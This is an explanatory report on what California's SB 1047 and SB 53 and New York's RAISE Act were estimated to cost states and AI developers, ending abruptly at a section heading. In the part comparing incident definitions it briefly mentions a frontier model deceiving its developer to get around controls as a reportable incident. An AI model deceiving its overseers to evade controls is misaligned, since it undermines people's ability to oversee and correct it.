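# What California's and New York's frontier AI safety bills were estimated to cost

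## What the three bills require, and which costs can be counted

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are bills on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models, commonly called frontier models. They place duties on developers, the companies that train the models, and identify frontier models mainly by whether their training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bills address rare but very large harms, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Supporters and opponents have disagreed since 2024 about what the duties would cost, partly because their estimates cover different versions of the bills or different kinds of cost.

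California moved first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by Senator Scott Wiener, which passed both houses in late August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state needed safety rules but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

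The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act announced its passage through the state senate on 12 June 2025 (Gounardes 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature pass a chapter amendment. In New York, a chapter amendment is a later bill that makes the changes the governor and legislature agreed on when the original was signed. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

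### The provisions side by side

The RAISE Act has two columns in the table because the text passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) differs from the amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) in almost every row related to cost.

| | SB 1047 as passed (August 2024) | SB 53 as signed (September 2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) |
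|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost; also of large fine-tuned versions costing over $10 million | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); fullest duties for large frontier developers (over $500 million in annual revenue) | Developers with at least one frontier model, defined as above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost or distilled from such a model for over $5 million, and over $100 million spent in total on training such models | Same two tiers as SB 53 |
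| Safety framework | "Safety and security protocol" before training begins; publish with redactions; review yearly | Large developers publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics; review yearly | "Safety and security protocol" before deployment; publish with redactions; review yearly | Same ten topics as SB 53, described "in detail" |
| Reports | Yearly compliance statement to the Attorney General, signed by a senior officer; detailed test records | Transparency report with each new model; large developers add risk summaries and send the state summaries on internal use, by default every three months | Protocol to state agencies; detailed test records | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
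| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | None | None |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | None | Yes | None |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for employees who handle critical safety risks | None | None |
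| Maximum penalties | 10% of the model's training-compute cost, then 30%, for violations causing harm or imminent danger; damages also available | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing the disclosure statement |
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Replaced before taking effect | In force from 1 January 2027 |

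The deadlines in the incidents row apply to different events. SB 1047 counted the theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), or a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a critical safety incident generally involves actual death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. SB 1047 and New York's final law both set a 72-hour deadline, but they would produce very different numbers of reports from the same company in the same year.

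### Why the version matters

SB 53 changed substantially in its last two months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, proposed amendments that would require yearly audits by outside firms, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The same amendments limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. A later edition of the analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes the legislature then made to address opponents' concerns. It removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and let developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal model use instead of disclosing them publicly. An estimate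 based on the summer text would therefore include the cost of audits that SB 53 doesn't require, and it would apply the fullest duties to firms with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which now have only the lighter ones.

SB 1047 had also changed, partly in the other direction. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) appeared in June 2024, the bill would have started audits in 2028 and created a Frontier Model Division that charged developers fees to cover its running costs. The version that passed in August moved the start of audits to 2026 and sent the compliance paperwork to the Attorney General. It also based penalties on the cost of computing power alone, while the June draft had used all the model's development costs except labour.

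In New York the largest change was in the penalties, which fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment also made revenue the test of who counts as a large developer. A start-up that had spent $200 million training one frontier model and sold nothing would have had every duty under the June text, but would have only the lighter tier under the March text. A company with large revenue from other business that trained a frontier model from scratch for $60 million would go from no duties to the full set.

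The old penalty figures in New York's June RAISE Act are also hard to rank against California's. SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% and 30% of a model's computing cost. At $100 million, the bill's threshold for a newly trained model, those caps come to $10 million and $30 million, the same as in the June RAISE Act. For a $1 billion training run, they would come to $100 million and $300 million. But SB 1047 allowed these penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent danger, while the June RAISE Act allowed its penalties for any breach of its safety and transparency duties.

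eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the bill's requirements, but the text that passed does not require them. A cost estimate based on that article would have wrongly included a yearly audit for every covered company.

### The kinds of cost

People debating the bills tend to use "cost" for at least six different things. Different groups bear these costs, and some are much easier to count than others.

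State spending is what public agencies pay to receive reports, hire staff and bring cases. A fiscal analysis, a legislative committee's estimate of a bill's effect on the public budget, covers only this spending. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimates the cost of work by bodies such as the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Justice. It also estimates the cost of planning CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster unrelated to developers' compliance. None of these sums is a cost to industry. New York's amended act, however, charges large frontier developers pro rata shares of what the state spends on running the law, so adding state spending to developers' costs would count that money twice.

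Paperwork is the easiest of the developer's costs to estimate, because the statutes fix which documents a firm must produce and how often. An analyst multiplies the number of documents by the hours each one takes, called burden hours, and then by an hourly wage. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that releases three new models in a year must produce three transparency reports, one review of its framework and, on the default schedule, four summaries of the risks from internal use. The hours per document are a matter of judgement, because the law gives little guidance on length and a document covering ten topics could run to ten pages or a hundred.

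New York's final law leaves a little more room for doubt here. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, and the lists of topics match. But SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the RAISE Act requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each one. The state's new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, may also add reporting requirements by rule, so any estimate of New York's paperwork made before those rules exist is a minimum.

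The cost of testing and security work is harder to attribute to the bills. SB 1047 directly required a developer to protect the model against theft, build the shutdown capability, test for critical harms and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. SB 53 sets no particular standard for tests or safeguards. It requires a large developer to publish how it handles catastrophic risk and then to comply with what it published. The cost of this work under SB 53 therefore depends on what each developer commits to, and two companies with similar models could spend quite different amounts.

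An audit fee is easier to estimate because a firm can ask for a quote, but the total should also include the staff time spent answering the auditor's questions. Of the four texts, only SB 1047 requires an audit.

Delay could be the largest cost and is the hardest to observe. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act barred release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a dispute about risk could have held up a product. The final laws contain no such bar. They still require the transparency report at or before release, and New York does not allow a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, so a delay in either document would delay the model. A company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in a little under $10 million a week, so a delay that cost it a tenth of one week's sales would come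 close to SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The statutes alone don't show whether the paperwork actually delays releases.

Exposure to penalties and lawsuits is a different kind of cost, because a company that complies should pay no penalty. The expected cost is the chance of a violation multiplied by the likely sum, and a statute sets only the maximum sum. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, complained in a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's floor analysis that SB 53 "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". The signed law makes $1 million the maximum and ties the amount to the severity of the violation. That penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. SB 1047 was more open-ended, since the Attorney General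 could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and court orders. Firms also pay lawyers to reduce their exposure, and those fees are a cost whether or not anyone sues.

### Incremental cost

Even a careful count of hours can mislead if it includes work the company would have done anyway. Incremental cost is only the cost that the law adds.

Suppose a firm already spends 400 staff hours writing a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and limits. When SB 53 comes into force, the card lacks two required items: the languages the model supports, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part in the risk assessments. Adding them takes 10 hours. The firm doesn't need to write a second document, because under SB 53 a system card can serve as the transparency report if it includes the required items. In this invented example, the full cost of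 producing the document is 410 hours and the incremental cost is 10. Two analysts who agree on the facts could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of 41, depending on which cost they count.

However, the example leaves out some of the work the law can add. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Sentences in the old card that once risked only embarrassment can now bring a penalty, so a prudent firm may have its lawyers read the whole card. If that takes 30 hours, the law adds 40 hours of work in total, four times the 10 hours needed for the two missing items.

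The incremental cost also depends on what the firm would have done without the law, which may differ from what it did last year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If that is right, companies would eventually drop some of their voluntary work without the law, so a baseline fixed in 2025 would understate both the law's incremental cost and its effect on safety.

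Davis Polk advises developers to reuse for New York the compliance procedures they built for California. For a firm that already complies with SB 53, the RAISE Act's incremental cost consists of faster incident reports, the disclosure statement, the state's fee, and any further detail that New York's wording and rules may require. If separate estimates for the two states each include the full cost of a framework, adding them together counts that cost twice.

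The claim that developers were already doing most of the work has been part of the debate from the start. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. The findings in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act include a milder version of the claim, that the major developers publish frameworks voluntarily but not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. Judging such claims against the cost figures requires knowing how each estimate was made, including which version of the bill and which kinds of cost it covered. It also requires knowing how far the estimates differ when they cover the same thing, and how much of the work developers were already doing.

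## What the states expected to spend, and what they budgeted

State spending is the best documented of these costs. A California bill that would cost the state money has to pass an appropriations committee in each house, and each committee's staff write a fiscal analysis before the vote. The figures in these analyses indicate how much work the state expected to do, and they exclude developers' own spending.

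### How the committees build an estimate

Each agency that would gain duties under the bill first tells the committee how many people it would have to hire and which contracts it would have to sign. The committee's staff then assess the request, sometimes accepting it and sometimes adding their own cost range beside it.

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations analyzed SB 53 for a hearing on 20 August 2025. California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need eight positions (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and some outside consultants. It estimated the cost at $1.1 million in the 2025-26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, and told the committee that it could not absorb the work within its existing budget. The committee likewise described the cost as "likely in the low millions of dollars annually".

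The Government Operations Agency, which was to plan the proposed public computing cluster, CalCompute, estimated a cost of $2.5 million but could not break the sum down. The committee was less willing to adopt this figure and gave a range from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars.

The committee gave no total for other costs. It described what the Labor Commissioner would have spent enforcing the whistleblower rules as unknown but potentially significant. It estimated that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run, but didn't estimate how many hours would be needed. At that rate, a ten-day trial sitting six hours a day would cost $60,000, about a quarter of the yearly cost of one Justice position. The committee classed court time as a "cost pressure" because California doesn't fund its courts by workload, so more cases wouldn't automatically bring the courts more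 money but might lead to demands for it.

The August version of SB 53 still included yearly outside audits. The committee did not estimate their cost, because the developers would pay the auditors. The audits created state work only for the Department of Justice, which would receive a short summary of each one and include the results in a yearly report. Estimating the cost to the companies would take a separate analysis, like the one California did for its privacy rules.

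### SB 1047's regulator and its fees

According to the bill history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Senate and Assembly appropriations committees each placed SB 1047 on the suspense file in 2024. This is a list of bills with significant state costs that a committee holds and then considers as a group. The Senate committee released the bill on 16 May and the Assembly committee on 15 August, both with amendments.

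For most of that time, the main regulatory expense in the bill was the Frontier Model Division. According to the July 2024 digest of the bill, which Plural Policy reproduces, the division would have reviewed developers' yearly compliance certificates, published summaries of its findings, and written regulations updating the definition of a covered model. The fees it charged developers would have gone into a dedicated fund, which it could have spent only with the legislature's approval.

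Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional (*California Senate Passes SB 1047*) that he thought the division would probably start with dozens of staff. He assumed that filing the certificate would cost a developer tens of thousands of dollars or more. Neither number came from the state. The Justice Department's estimate for SB 53 works out at about $250,000 a year per position, including consultants. At that rate, two dozen staff would cost about $6 million a year.

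Ball also reported that the Senate committee's analysis listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's leading costs, and he credited Lauren Wagner with noticing the line. He read it as a sign that the state was preparing to treat AI development as a crime. The line likely came from the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. According to the July digest, this requirement expanded the scope of a crime. The state might therefore have to pay to incarcerate anyone convicted.

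Ball quoted no dollar figure, though, and the phrase alone is weak evidence of how many people the state expected to imprison, because appropriations staff list any cost that a bill makes possible. The SB 53 analysis, for example, has entries for whistleblower cases and court hearings, though the committee did not try to predict how many there would be.

The bill as passed no longer included the perjury clause, the Frontier Model Division or the division's fund. It still required a statement of compliance, but its digest doesn't mention perjury. The board that was to supervise the division remained, inside the Government Operations Agency, to approve regulations. The digest mentions no fees on developers, so general state funds would presumably have paid for the remaining work.

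The legislature made these last amendments on 19 and 22 August 2024, after the latest appropriations analysis in BillSponsor's list, which is dated 5 August. Committees do revise their estimates. At the start of a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Senator Anthony Portantino said staff post an addendum with new fiscal impacts for each bill the committee amends that day. BillSponsor lists a second Senate analysis of SB 1047, dated 16 May, but only one from the Assembly committee. The estimates in those three documents therefore apply to a bill with a fee-charging regulator and a perjury clause, neither of which was in the version Newsom vetoed.

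The Justice Department's August 2025 estimate for SB 53 may be a better guide to the Attorney General's costs under the final SB 1047. Under both bills, the office would receive incident reports, have some access to audit results, and bring civil actions. On that basis, eight positions and $2 million a year is a reasonable starting guess. It could well be too low, because SB 1047 also required a compliance statement from each developer and treated some events that harmed nobody as incidents.

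### SB 53 from estimate to budget proposal

SB 53's estimates changed within a few weeks because the legislature moved the work between agencies. In the August version, the Attorney General would set up incident reporting, review the reports, publish a yearly summary and decide by regulation whether to update the definition of a large developer. The amendments of 5 September gave the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, and the review of definitions to the Department of Technology, which would only advise the legislature. The Attorney General's Department of Justice kept civil enforcement and a yearly report on whistleblowers.

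The appropriations committee then revised its figures, and the California Legislature's floor analysis gives the revised figures. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 28 May 2026, contains the first budget proposals that followed. The table leaves out CalCompute.

| Agency | Estimate, August 2025 | Estimate, September 2025 | Proposal for 2026-27 |
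|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million in 2025-26, then $2 million a year; eight positions | Unknown; at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hires staff for enforcement | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year; eight positions |
| Office of Emergency Services | No entry | Possibly the low millions a year, plus one-time set-up costs | $618,000 a year; two positions |
| Department of Technology | No entry | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year | Department not on this agenda |
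| Labor Commissioner | Unknown, potentially significant | Unknown, potentially significant | Office not on this agenda |
| Courts | About $1,000 per courtroom hour | About $1,000 per courtroom hour | No SB 53 entry |

The two proposals add up to about $2.8 million in 2026-27 and $2.7 million a year afterwards, for ten positions. The total is reasonably consistent with the September estimates, but the split between the agencies is different. In September the committee expected Emergency Services to bear most of the predictable cost and could give only a minimum estimate for Justice, whereas the proposals give Justice 78% of the money.

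The proposed budget for Emergency Services is well below the committee's estimate. Part of the gap may be because the two cover different tasks. The September estimate covered yearly public reports and possible regulations, with a warning about separate IT spending. The budget entry describes one system for developers and the public to report incidents and another for developers to confidentially submit summaries of their internal risk assessments. The routine workload should also be light. If six companies counted as large frontier developers and all followed the default three-month schedule, they would send 24 summaries a year, or 12 for each of the two new employees. The number of reports from the public is harder to predict because anyone can file one.

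The Justice proposal is several times the September floor estimate and slightly above the August one. It has the same eight positions as in August, when the department was still going to run the incident-reporting system. The agenda gives no breakdown of the posts. Perhaps the department always expected investigations and lawsuits to take most of its staff's time, so losing the incident reports saved little. Or it may have carried its earlier request forward with few changes. In either case, the proposal funds permanent staff, whereas in the September estimate the cost depended largely on whether the Attorney General brought cases. Anyone relying on the floor analysis alone would probably have underestimated the Justice cost and overestimated the Emergency Services cost.

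The $2.8 million is also incomplete. If the Department of Technology's work costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, as the committee thought possible, the yearly total would be between $3 million and $4 million. Whistleblower enforcement and court time would add to that.

For comparison, another entry on the same agenda would give the Department of Justice four positions and $1.2 million to enforce another state law, the California AI Transparency Act. That is half as many positions as it would get for SB 53. Emergency Services would get three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations, slightly more than it would get for frontier AI.

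Both SB 53 proposals in the agenda draw on the General Fund, the state's main pool of tax revenue, while the money for the AI Transparency Act would come from the Unfair Competition Law Fund. California's frontier developers therefore pay for SB 53's oversight only through their ordinary taxes, without a fee like the one SB 1047 once included.

All these sums are proposals. The subcommittee's vote-only calendar listed both SB 53 items with the recommendation "Approve as budgeted". The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* includes the same recommendation for both, without amounts. So the two houses had reached the same position before the final budget, but neither document appropriates money.

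The proposals also start on 1 July 2026, the first day of California's 2026-27 fiscal year, six months after SB 53 took effect on 1 January. The Justice Department had included $1.1 million for 2025-26 in its August estimate and had told the committee that it could carry out the bill only with extra funding. The SB 53 entries on the May agenda include nothing for that year.

### CalCompute

The fiscal analyses of the safety rules also cover CalCompute, which is meant to support AI research and safety testing but adds no duties for developers.

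The plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, shrank during the debate over SB 1047. Under the July 2024 version, the Department of Technology would have commissioned consultants to create the cluster, including a cloud platform that the state fully owned and hosted. The version that passed only required a consortium to write a plan for it, and only if the legislature provided money in a budget act. SB 53 kept the smaller arrangement, with the plan due by 1 January 2027.

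The Government Operations Agency's $2.5 million estimate is therefore for producing a report. It covers expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project and do the research. The agency expected to rely on contract workers because the deadline was short. Consortium members are unpaid, but the state reimburses their expenses. The agency's estimate left out these reimbursements, which the appropriations committee thought might add anywhere from a few thousand dollars to the low tens of thousands.

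Building and running the cluster would cost more, but no one had estimated how much. SB 53 asks the consortium to place CalCompute within the University of California if it can. The committee expected this to create unknown but potentially significant cost pressures for the university, which could use private donations to offset some of them.

Including CalCompute in the cost of SB 53 makes the regulation look considerably more expensive than it is. The August 2025 estimates total $5.6 million over fiscal years 2025-26 and 2026-27, counting only entries with a firm figure. The CalCompute plan accounts for $2.5 million of that, or about 45%. If the legislature never funds the plan, that cost disappears and the developers' duties don't change.

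### New York's office and the charge on developers

Unlike California, New York pays for its law through the pro rata charge on large frontier developers, so hiring more staff there directly raises those developers' costs.

The size of the charge depends on what the new office inside the Department of Financial Services has to do. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a wider set of tasks than California gave to Emergency Services. Besides receiving incident reports and risk summaries, the office will process disclosure statements that name everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer, now or in the past five years. It may write regulations and recognise federal rules as a substitute for some of the state's own. From January 2028 it must report to the governor and legislature. It must give notice and hold a hearing before it fines a developer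 over a disclosure statement, so it will need some legal staff of its own. The state's Attorney General handles lawsuits over other violations.

California's proposals allow a rough estimate of such a charge. Suppose five large developers split New York's costs equally. If New York spent only what California proposes for Emergency Services, each would pay about $124,000 a year. If it spent as much as California proposes for Emergency Services and Justice together, each would pay about $560,000. New York could spend more or less than either amount. The higher charge is about 0.1% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which a developer enters the top tier, and would be a far smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue.

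Each company's share depends as much on the number of paying companies as on the size of the budget. An office has fixed costs, such as a secure system for confidential reports, that hardly change with the number of developers. If there were three large developers instead of five, each would pay about $940,000 instead of $560,000. For a company just over the revenue threshold, this could be a larger yearly expense than updating documents it already publishes.

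### A commission for comparison

California's budget proposals fund the state mostly to receive documents and to act when something goes wrong. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on fiscal matters, and the Department of Finance estimated the cost of a much more active regulator. They were reviewing a proposed ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members.

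The commission would register frontier AI companies and decide each year which ones to regulate. Those companies would submit plans for protecting the public from harms including job losses and loss of human control, and the commission would decide whether to certify them. It could also issue emergency orders, carry out audits, certify independent evaluators and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of an AI system's capabilities. The two offices estimated that this would probably cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, including costs to the Department of Justice and the courts.

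The bottom of that range, $20 million a year, is still about seven times what the May 2026 agenda proposed for SB 53. Most of the difference comes from the type of work. An official who certifies a company's plan has to understand the technology well enough to defend the decision in court, and the Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to need technical experts. Under SB 53, a developer publishes its framework without asking for approval, and the state's lawyers need to study it closely only if they suspect the company has broken the law.

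The initiative would have companies pay for nearly all of this. Registration fees would rise with a company's California-derived revenue, and yearly assessments could reach 0.5% of that revenue or, in some cases, of its California research spending. Penalties would also go into the commission's fund. If the first fees didn't cover the cost of setting up the commission, the state could lend it up to $10 million from the General Fund, with interest. A company with $500 million in California-derived revenue could owe $2.5 million a year in assessments, nearly as much as the whole SB 53 proposal for Justice and Emergency Services. At the full 0.5% rate, assessments would raise $20 million if the regulated companies had $4 billion in such revenue between them.

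The letter also describes a possible effect on tax revenue that the appropriations committee did not list for SB 53. Companies might respond to the commission's oversight by changing their research, development or investment in California, which would affect tax revenue if it altered their profits or the number of people they employed in the state. The Legislative Analyst's Office and the Department of Finance said it was uncertain whether this would happen and did not estimate the amount.

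## Estimates of the hours and money a developer would need

No state agency appears to have published an estimate of what these bills would cost developers. The most detailed estimate comes from Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He asked several large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply with it.

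### Rinehart's estimate for the RAISE Act

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), published on 11 June 2025, gives the models' estimates as 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart described the first-year work as a job for one full-time employee. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the estimates equal about half to one and a third employees in the first year, and seven weeks to about nine months of one person's time in each later year.

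The width of the range reflects only how much the models' estimates differed. Rinehart took the differences as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be in practice, but they could equally mean that language models are unreliable at this kind of estimate. He also asked for the full cost of compliance, not the incremental cost, although his article quotes the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, as expecting few changes at most AI companies.

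The estimate seems to cover an early version of the bill. Rinehart's article describes penalties of 5% of a developer's computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, and it lists a yearly outside audit and whistleblower protections among the duties. All of these appear in the text introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025). Rinehart doesn't name the version he gave the models, but it was probably this one or the next.

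The next version, also from the New York State Senate, replaced the percentages with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million and kept the audit. The version that passed in June, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), omits the audit and the whistleblower section. It also no longer requires companies to write a safety protocol before they start training their first frontier model. The bill's senate sponsor announced its passage the day after Rinehart's article appeared, so the estimate was already out of date.

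The chapter amendment then replaced the June version entirely. Rinehart repeated his figures in September 2025 without recalculating them, and no one appears to have produced a new estimate for the final law.

Some of the work he counted carries over to the final law. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the commentator Borgia finds many conceptual similarities between the old safety protocol and the new frontier AI framework, but thinks the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. The final law also requires new documents, so some of the changes add hours and others reduce them.

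### An itemised estimate from Claude

Rinehart's article gives totals without listing tasks. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a Claude output published by an anonymous user, is more detailed and assigns hours to eight groups of tasks. Comparing it with the June text shows how much of the estimated work the bill no longer required when it passed.

| Task | First-year hours | Hours in each later year | In the June 2025 text? |
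|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the safety protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 | Yes |
| Keeping records of the protocol and tests | 200–300 | 100–150 | Yes |
| Publishing the protocol and sending it to the state | 150–200 | 60–80 | Yes |
| Arranging the yearly audit | 300–400 | 200–280 | No |
| Reporting safety incidents | 100–150 | 50–80 | Yes |
| Protecting and informing employees | 200–250 | 60–80 | No |
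| Legal work, contracts and training of senior staff | 400–500 | 200–250 | In part |
| Preparing a protocol before training a first frontier model | 150–200 | 50–75 | No |
| Sum of the items | 1,900–2,600 | 800–1,115 | |
| Total stated in the output | 2,100–2,800 | 1,200–1,600 | |

The output may be from one of Rinehart's runs, but nothing confirms this. It is written as a compliance officer's assessment, and he had asked models to act as compliance officers in an earlier test. Its highest figure for later years, 1,600 hours, matches his exactly. Its highest first-year figure is 2,800 hours and his is 2,810, though his could have come from another model. But the output describes the version of the bill with $10 million and $30 million penalties, while his article describes the version with penalties set as percentages. A copy of his earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in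 the U.S.?*, on the forum LessWrong lists six published chats, all about other rules.

Whoever ran the prompt, the output's stated totals exceed the sum of its items by 200 hours in the first year and by 400 to 485 hours, or roughly 45% to 50%, in each later year. The hours within each group of tasks add up correctly, so the mistake is only in the grand totals. The output gives these totals in its opening summary, before it lists any tasks. Because a language model produces text in order, Claude probably wrote plausible totals first and then plausible tasks, without adding up the hours. If this is Rinehart's run, his upper figure of 1,600 hours a year comes from this mistake, and the listed tasks add up to only 1,115.

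The sum is too high for an established developer because it includes hours for preparing a protocol before training, a duty that applied only to companies that did not yet count as large developers. The output marks those hours "if applicable". Without them, the items come to 1,750 to 2,400 hours in the first year. Removing the audit and employee items as well, to match the text that passed, leaves 1,250 to 1,750 hours in the first year and 490 to 680 in later years. The June text also dropped a clause that voided contract terms shifting liability to customers, which would remove much of the 150 to 200 hours Claude had allowed for reviewing contracts.

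Some of the individual estimates look too high and others too low. Claude estimated that posting and documenting a workplace notice would take 40 to 50 hours, which seems far too many. It estimated 80 to 120 hours for the initial documentation of protocols and tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, but a company that runs hundreds of tests on each model could easily need more. Rinehart and the anonymous user had no time records from a developer to check these guesses against.

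### How the method compares with official estimates

Rinehart had already tried the method in March, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), on three rules that had government cost estimates. Two were additions to California's consumer privacy rules. One requires businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information in ways that could seriously affect privacy. The other requires businesses to tell consumers when software makes significant decisions about them, such as on loans or jobs, and to let them opt out. Economists at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University had estimated for the state what both would cost.

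The third was a reporting rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce. Companies with advanced AI models or computing clusters above certain technical thresholds would have had to report to the bureau every quarter and answer any follow-up questions within 30 days. The table gives hours per company.

| Rule and period | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
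|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California risk assessments, later years | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| California automated decisions, later years | 36–108 | 40–150 | Higher than official |
| Commerce Department reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude); 380 (Grok) |

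Rinehart concluded in March that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". The first-year results don't fully support this. ChatGPT's range for automated decisions is lower than the official one at both ends, and so is its figure for the Commerce rule. In September he said more cautiously that the results were usually close to the official figures in the first year but much higher afterwards. That fits the table better, although Claude's estimate for the Commerce rule was still more than three times the official figure.

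Comparing the two sets of estimates could not show which was closer to the hours companies would actually spend. The official figures also have weaknesses. The economists arrived at 120 hours for a risk assessment after talking to people in industry, but for automated decisions they relied mainly on their own understanding of the rules. They assumed that costs in later years would be 15% to 30% of first-year costs.

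Rinehart also cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 official estimates of paperwork. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Official estimates can be badly wrong in either direction, so a higher estimate from a language model isn't necessarily more accurate.

The RAISE Act figures depend heavily on the assumption about later years. If each later year takes 15% to 30% of the first-year hours, as the economists assumed, Rinehart's first-year range implies about 160 to 840 hours a year, compared with the models' estimate of 280 to 1,600. The models' estimate may be closer, because a frontier developer can release several AI models a year, each needing new tests and documents, whereas a business may only need to update its privacy assessment.

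The Commerce rule is the closest match to the frontier AI laws because it covered similar companies and also required regular reports. The bureau estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year for all covered companies together, and it expected to cover between zero and 15 companies. Dividing the hours equally among 15 companies gives the 333 hours each in the table. With four or five companies, the figure would be 1,250 or 1,000 hours each, which is about the same as Claude's estimate of 1,140. The apparent gap between Claude's estimate and the government's therefore depends largely on how many companies the bureau assumed.

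Three trade groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected that 5,000 hours was much too low for quarterly reporting. Rinehart's account of their filings doesn't include a figure from the groups themselves. It does report that Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments, thought companies could spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year on the Commerce rule. At 333 hours, that would be more than $1,700 an hour, so she must have assumed far more work or included other expenses. Her company is not a frontier developer, and the account includes no calculation behind her range.

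The Commerce figure also allows a rough update for New York's final law, whose risk summaries are also quarterly by default. The bureau's 333 hours come to about 83 per report. Claude's items for the protocol, publication, incident reports and legal work add up to 1,050 to 1,450 hours in the first year and 390 to 530 in later years. Adding 333 hours for the quarterly summaries gives about 1,400 to 1,800 hours in the first year and 720 to 860 in later years. Both totals fall within Rinehart's ranges. They leave out the disclosure statement and the transparency reports, which could each take hundreds of hours at a company that doesn't already write system cards.

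### Why the privacy rules cost billions

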